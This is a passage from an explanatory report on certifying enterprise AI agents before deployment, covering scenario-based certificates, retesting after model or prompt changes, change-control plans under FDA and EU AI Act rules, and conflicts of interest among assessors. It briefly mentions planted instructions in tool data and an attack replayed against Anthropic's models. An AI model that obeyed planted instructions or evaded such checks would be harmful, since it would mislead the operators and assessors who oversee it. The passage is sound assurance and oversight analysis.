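The certificate includes the map of tests so that another laboratory can repeat them. But Bena and colleagues leave the rules for keeping a certificate valid and changing it over its life to future work. They accept that many suppliers keep their training methods secret. In that case, the laboratory omits that evidence or relies on the supplier's documents, so a certificate for an agent built on a rented model would depend mostly on how the agent behaves in tests.

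### A certificate that software can read

In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose stricter rules for validity. Their agents work in banking, insurance and healthcare. During a shadow-mode trial at a Vietnamese bank, one missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a name-conversion rule had dropped the Vietnamese accents.

The design starts with an "operational envelope", which resembles an operational design domain but also includes permissions. It lists the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the conditions that must always hold, the regulations that apply and the agent's level of autonomy. Software then generates test scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts and rules. For each rule, it writes at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule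 and one in which the agent should detect a violation. If the rule has a numerical limit, it adds cases just above and below that limit. A telecoms version could test reroutes that would put 99 or 101 gigabits on a 100-gigabit standby link after a failure.

An agent is "Approved" if it passes at least 95% of the scenarios, "Conditional" if it passes between 80% and 95%, and "Rejected" if it passes fewer than 80%. An authorised person has to agree to the launch of a conditional agent. The certificate contains the envelope, scenarios, results, verdict, date and a cryptographic signature. A gate in the production system would read the verdict and block a rejected agent. The gate and the simulation software are still designs.

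A 95% pass mark is far too low for an agent with write access. If test performance carried over to service, an agent that made 200 changes a day could get ten of them wrong and still be "Approved". The pass rate also counts a badly worded reply the same as a blocked emergency call.

The experiment compared four ways of generating the scenarios. Each method produced 15 sets of 30 scenarios, so the four produced 1,800 altogether. Tuan and Sanyal checked the sets against 125 legal requirements and planted 25 faults in the agents' instructions to see whether the scenarios would expose them.

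| Information given to the scenario generator | Requirements covered | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| Invented users and types of scenario | 33% | 53% |
| Extracts from the ontology as plain text | 45% | 57% |
| The structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The structured ontology clearly covered more requirements than the invented users, and this result held when two other models generated the scenarios. It also covered more than the other two methods, but those differences could be due to chance. It caught the fewest faults, though with only 25 faults, that could be due to chance too.

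Under the design, a valid certificate requires tests that cover at least 95% of the applicable rules, and even the best method covered only about half that. Tuan and Sanyal had withheld 30% of the rules from the generator to make the comparison fairer, which probably lowered its score. Longer test sets would also help, because the sets had 30 scenarios and testing each of an industry's 25 requirements twice would take 50. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark either, so the experiment provides evidence about ways of writing tests but not about whether certified agents are safe.

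Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge several weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4 both generated the scenarios and judged them, and one author designed both the ontology and the checklist of requirements. Tuan also founded the company that makes the platform under test. If the ontology lacks a rule, generating more scenarios cannot fix the resulting blind spot.

### Which evidence survives a change

The trust certificate becomes invalid if anyone changes the agent's code, its model version or the ontology. This rule is simple and prevents arguments about whether a change is small. But it also discards evidence that still holds, and the certificate stays valid when the network changes unless somebody updates the ontology.

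European product law is more selective about what must be retested after a change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, cites official guidance that a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. The table applies this principle to a network agent.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | What to test again |
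|---|---|---|
| New model version | Tests of the pre-execution check's own rules, of rollback and of access limits | Everything about the agent's choices, and how often the check misses the new model's mistakes |
| Edited prompt | The same | The same, because instructions can alter any choice |
| New read-only tool | The same | Diagnosis, resistance to instructions planted in the new data, and the load the queries put on devices |
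| New tool with write access | Tests of the existing tools' access limits | The hazard analysis, the check's rules, rollback of the new commands, and the agent's choices |
| New rule in the check | How often the agent proposes harmful changes at its first attempt | The whole set of rules, including whether useful changes still pass, and how the agent reacts to refusals |
| New routers or links | Tests of the check's logic on stated inputs | The check's map, the digital twin's accuracy, and the agent on the new layout |

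Editing a prompt can affect an agent as much as changing its model, so operators need to test even short edits. The AICOM agent failed all 100 runs of a configuration task without written instructions and succeeded in all 100 with them.

A short retest of a new model version cannot preserve a strict limit on harmful changes. If the old version supported a limit of one in 100,000 and the new one completes 3,000 scenarios without a failure, the operator can claim a limit of only one in 1,000. To claim the old limit again, the operator has to repeat the full 300,000 scenarios unless there is other strong evidence about the new version.

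It would be practical for an operator to repeat the tests in simulation for each major model release but not for every prompt edit, so the operator would have to batch edits and test them together. Evidence from live operation is much harder to replace, because collecting it takes years and the supplier will probably have retired the model by then.

A change in one system can also undermine the evidence for another. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm after the operation. The supplier of the first system improves its accuracy for elderly patients. This changes the distribution of risk scores, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. In a network, a new alarm-reading agent could similarly give faults different severity ratings and cause the agent that plans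 the reroutes to make mistakes. The operator would have to test both agents together after changing either one.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical regulators can authorise some updates in advance instead of fully reviewing each one. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application for a device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the agreed methods. A change outside the plan may need a new review. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022.

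A plan for a network agent could work like this:

1. It would allow new versions of the same supplier's model, with the same tools and permissions.
2. It would specify the tests, such as 300,000 simulated faults, a new round of planted instructions and a month in shadow mode.
3. It would set the pass marks before anyone tested the new version.
4. It would keep the old version in service until the new one passed, and hand the work to engineers if the supplier withdrew the old version first.

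The plan would also have to cap the number of attempts. If the supplier submits ten versions that are each exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

The EU AI Act leaves room for similar plans for high-risk systems. A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. CERRE considers it uncertain whether a supplier's replacement of the underlying model qualifies when accuracy changes significantly, because the answer depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated. Providers therefore have a reason to anticipate a broad range of changes in that assessment. The FDA examines a manufacturer's plan before authorising it, but an infrastructure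 provider under the AI Act assesses its own system and would also judge whether a later change fits its own plan.

If the operator makes a substantial modification, for example by adding an unplanned write tool, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

The amended Article 111, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts agents that go into service before 2 December 2027 only until their design changes significantly. A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an older agent may never have had a conformity assessment, so it may have no change plan covered by one. Replacing the model could therefore end an older agent's exemption, even though a newer agent's change plan could allow the same replacement without a new assessment.

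### Who pays the assessor

AIUC writes the requirements for its own scheme, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. It also helps clients fix their weaknesses before the tests, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid agencies to rate the securities they issued, which contributed to inflated ratings. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

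Schellman, the first accredited auditor, replies that it assesses clients but does not advise them. That keeps the auditor's work separate from the consulting, but AIUC still does both the consulting and the testing. AIUC's founders argue that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because failures by certified agents would cost them money. One of them told Fortune (2025) that insurance offers a third way to align incentives when companies' voluntary commitments prove unreliable.

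The founders' argument holds only to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself. If another insurer carried most of the risk and AIUC earned a commission, more certificates could raise AIUC's income without adding much to its exposure. Insurers also care most about losses they have to pay for. An agent that fills standby routes costs them nothing until a link fails, possibly after the policy has ended. But an insurer that covered several operators could see that they all depended on the same model, and would have a financial reason to worry about it.

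American legislators are debating the same conflict for the developers of the most advanced models. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals for the government to license private verifiers, which developers would usually choose and pay. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program with up to five verifiers. Supporters say that private verifiers understand the technology better than government agencies and that competition keeps their standards current. LawAI objects that developers can reward the most lenient verifier, and proposes requiring liability insurance instead.

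Regulators can also let the supplier pay for an assessment without letting it choose the assessor. The July amendment to the AI Act does this for some systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. When the Act requires an outside assessment of such a system, the European Commission appoints the assessor and the provider pays. The arrangement excludes critical infrastructure, where providers assess their own systems.

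The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends government-funded research centres that take no money from developers. It also objects to letting one agency both set a standard and decide who meets it, because nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It concedes that an extra assessor takes time and money but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and staff. Assessors for telecommunications would also need a realistic test network.

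### Who sees the model, and what a certificate hides

An independent assessor still needs access to the model. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), an opinion column, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK AI Security Institute access beforehand. Anthropic has not explained why, and the institute could not require it to give access. An assessor hired by a telephone operator would have even less influence, since the operator may rent its agent from a supplier that rents the model from someone else. A supplier can reasonably object that sharing a model's inner workings widely makes theft more likely, but it could let assessors test the exact version in service, with its full logs, on the supplier's own computers.

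Two parties with access can still disagree. Brinsa notes that Anthropic and the institute replayed the same attack by Mythos 5, but Anthropic was more confident than the institute that the newer models had really improved. A certificate with a single verdict would hide that disagreement, so assessors should publish it along with the result.

Critics also worry that a certificate makes people less careful. An operator might stop checking because it has one, much as Rogers relaxed its checks after the early phases of its upgrade went well. Brinsa proposes approving a specific combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls, and reopening the approval when any of them changes or an assumption turns out to be false.

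Zeltser still considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that somebody has tested agent-specific controls. He advises buyers to check which model versions and tools the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results. These checks are better than relying on a supplier's assurances, but the buyer has to know what to ask. A network operator should also ask whether any test included cutting another link after the agent had reported success.
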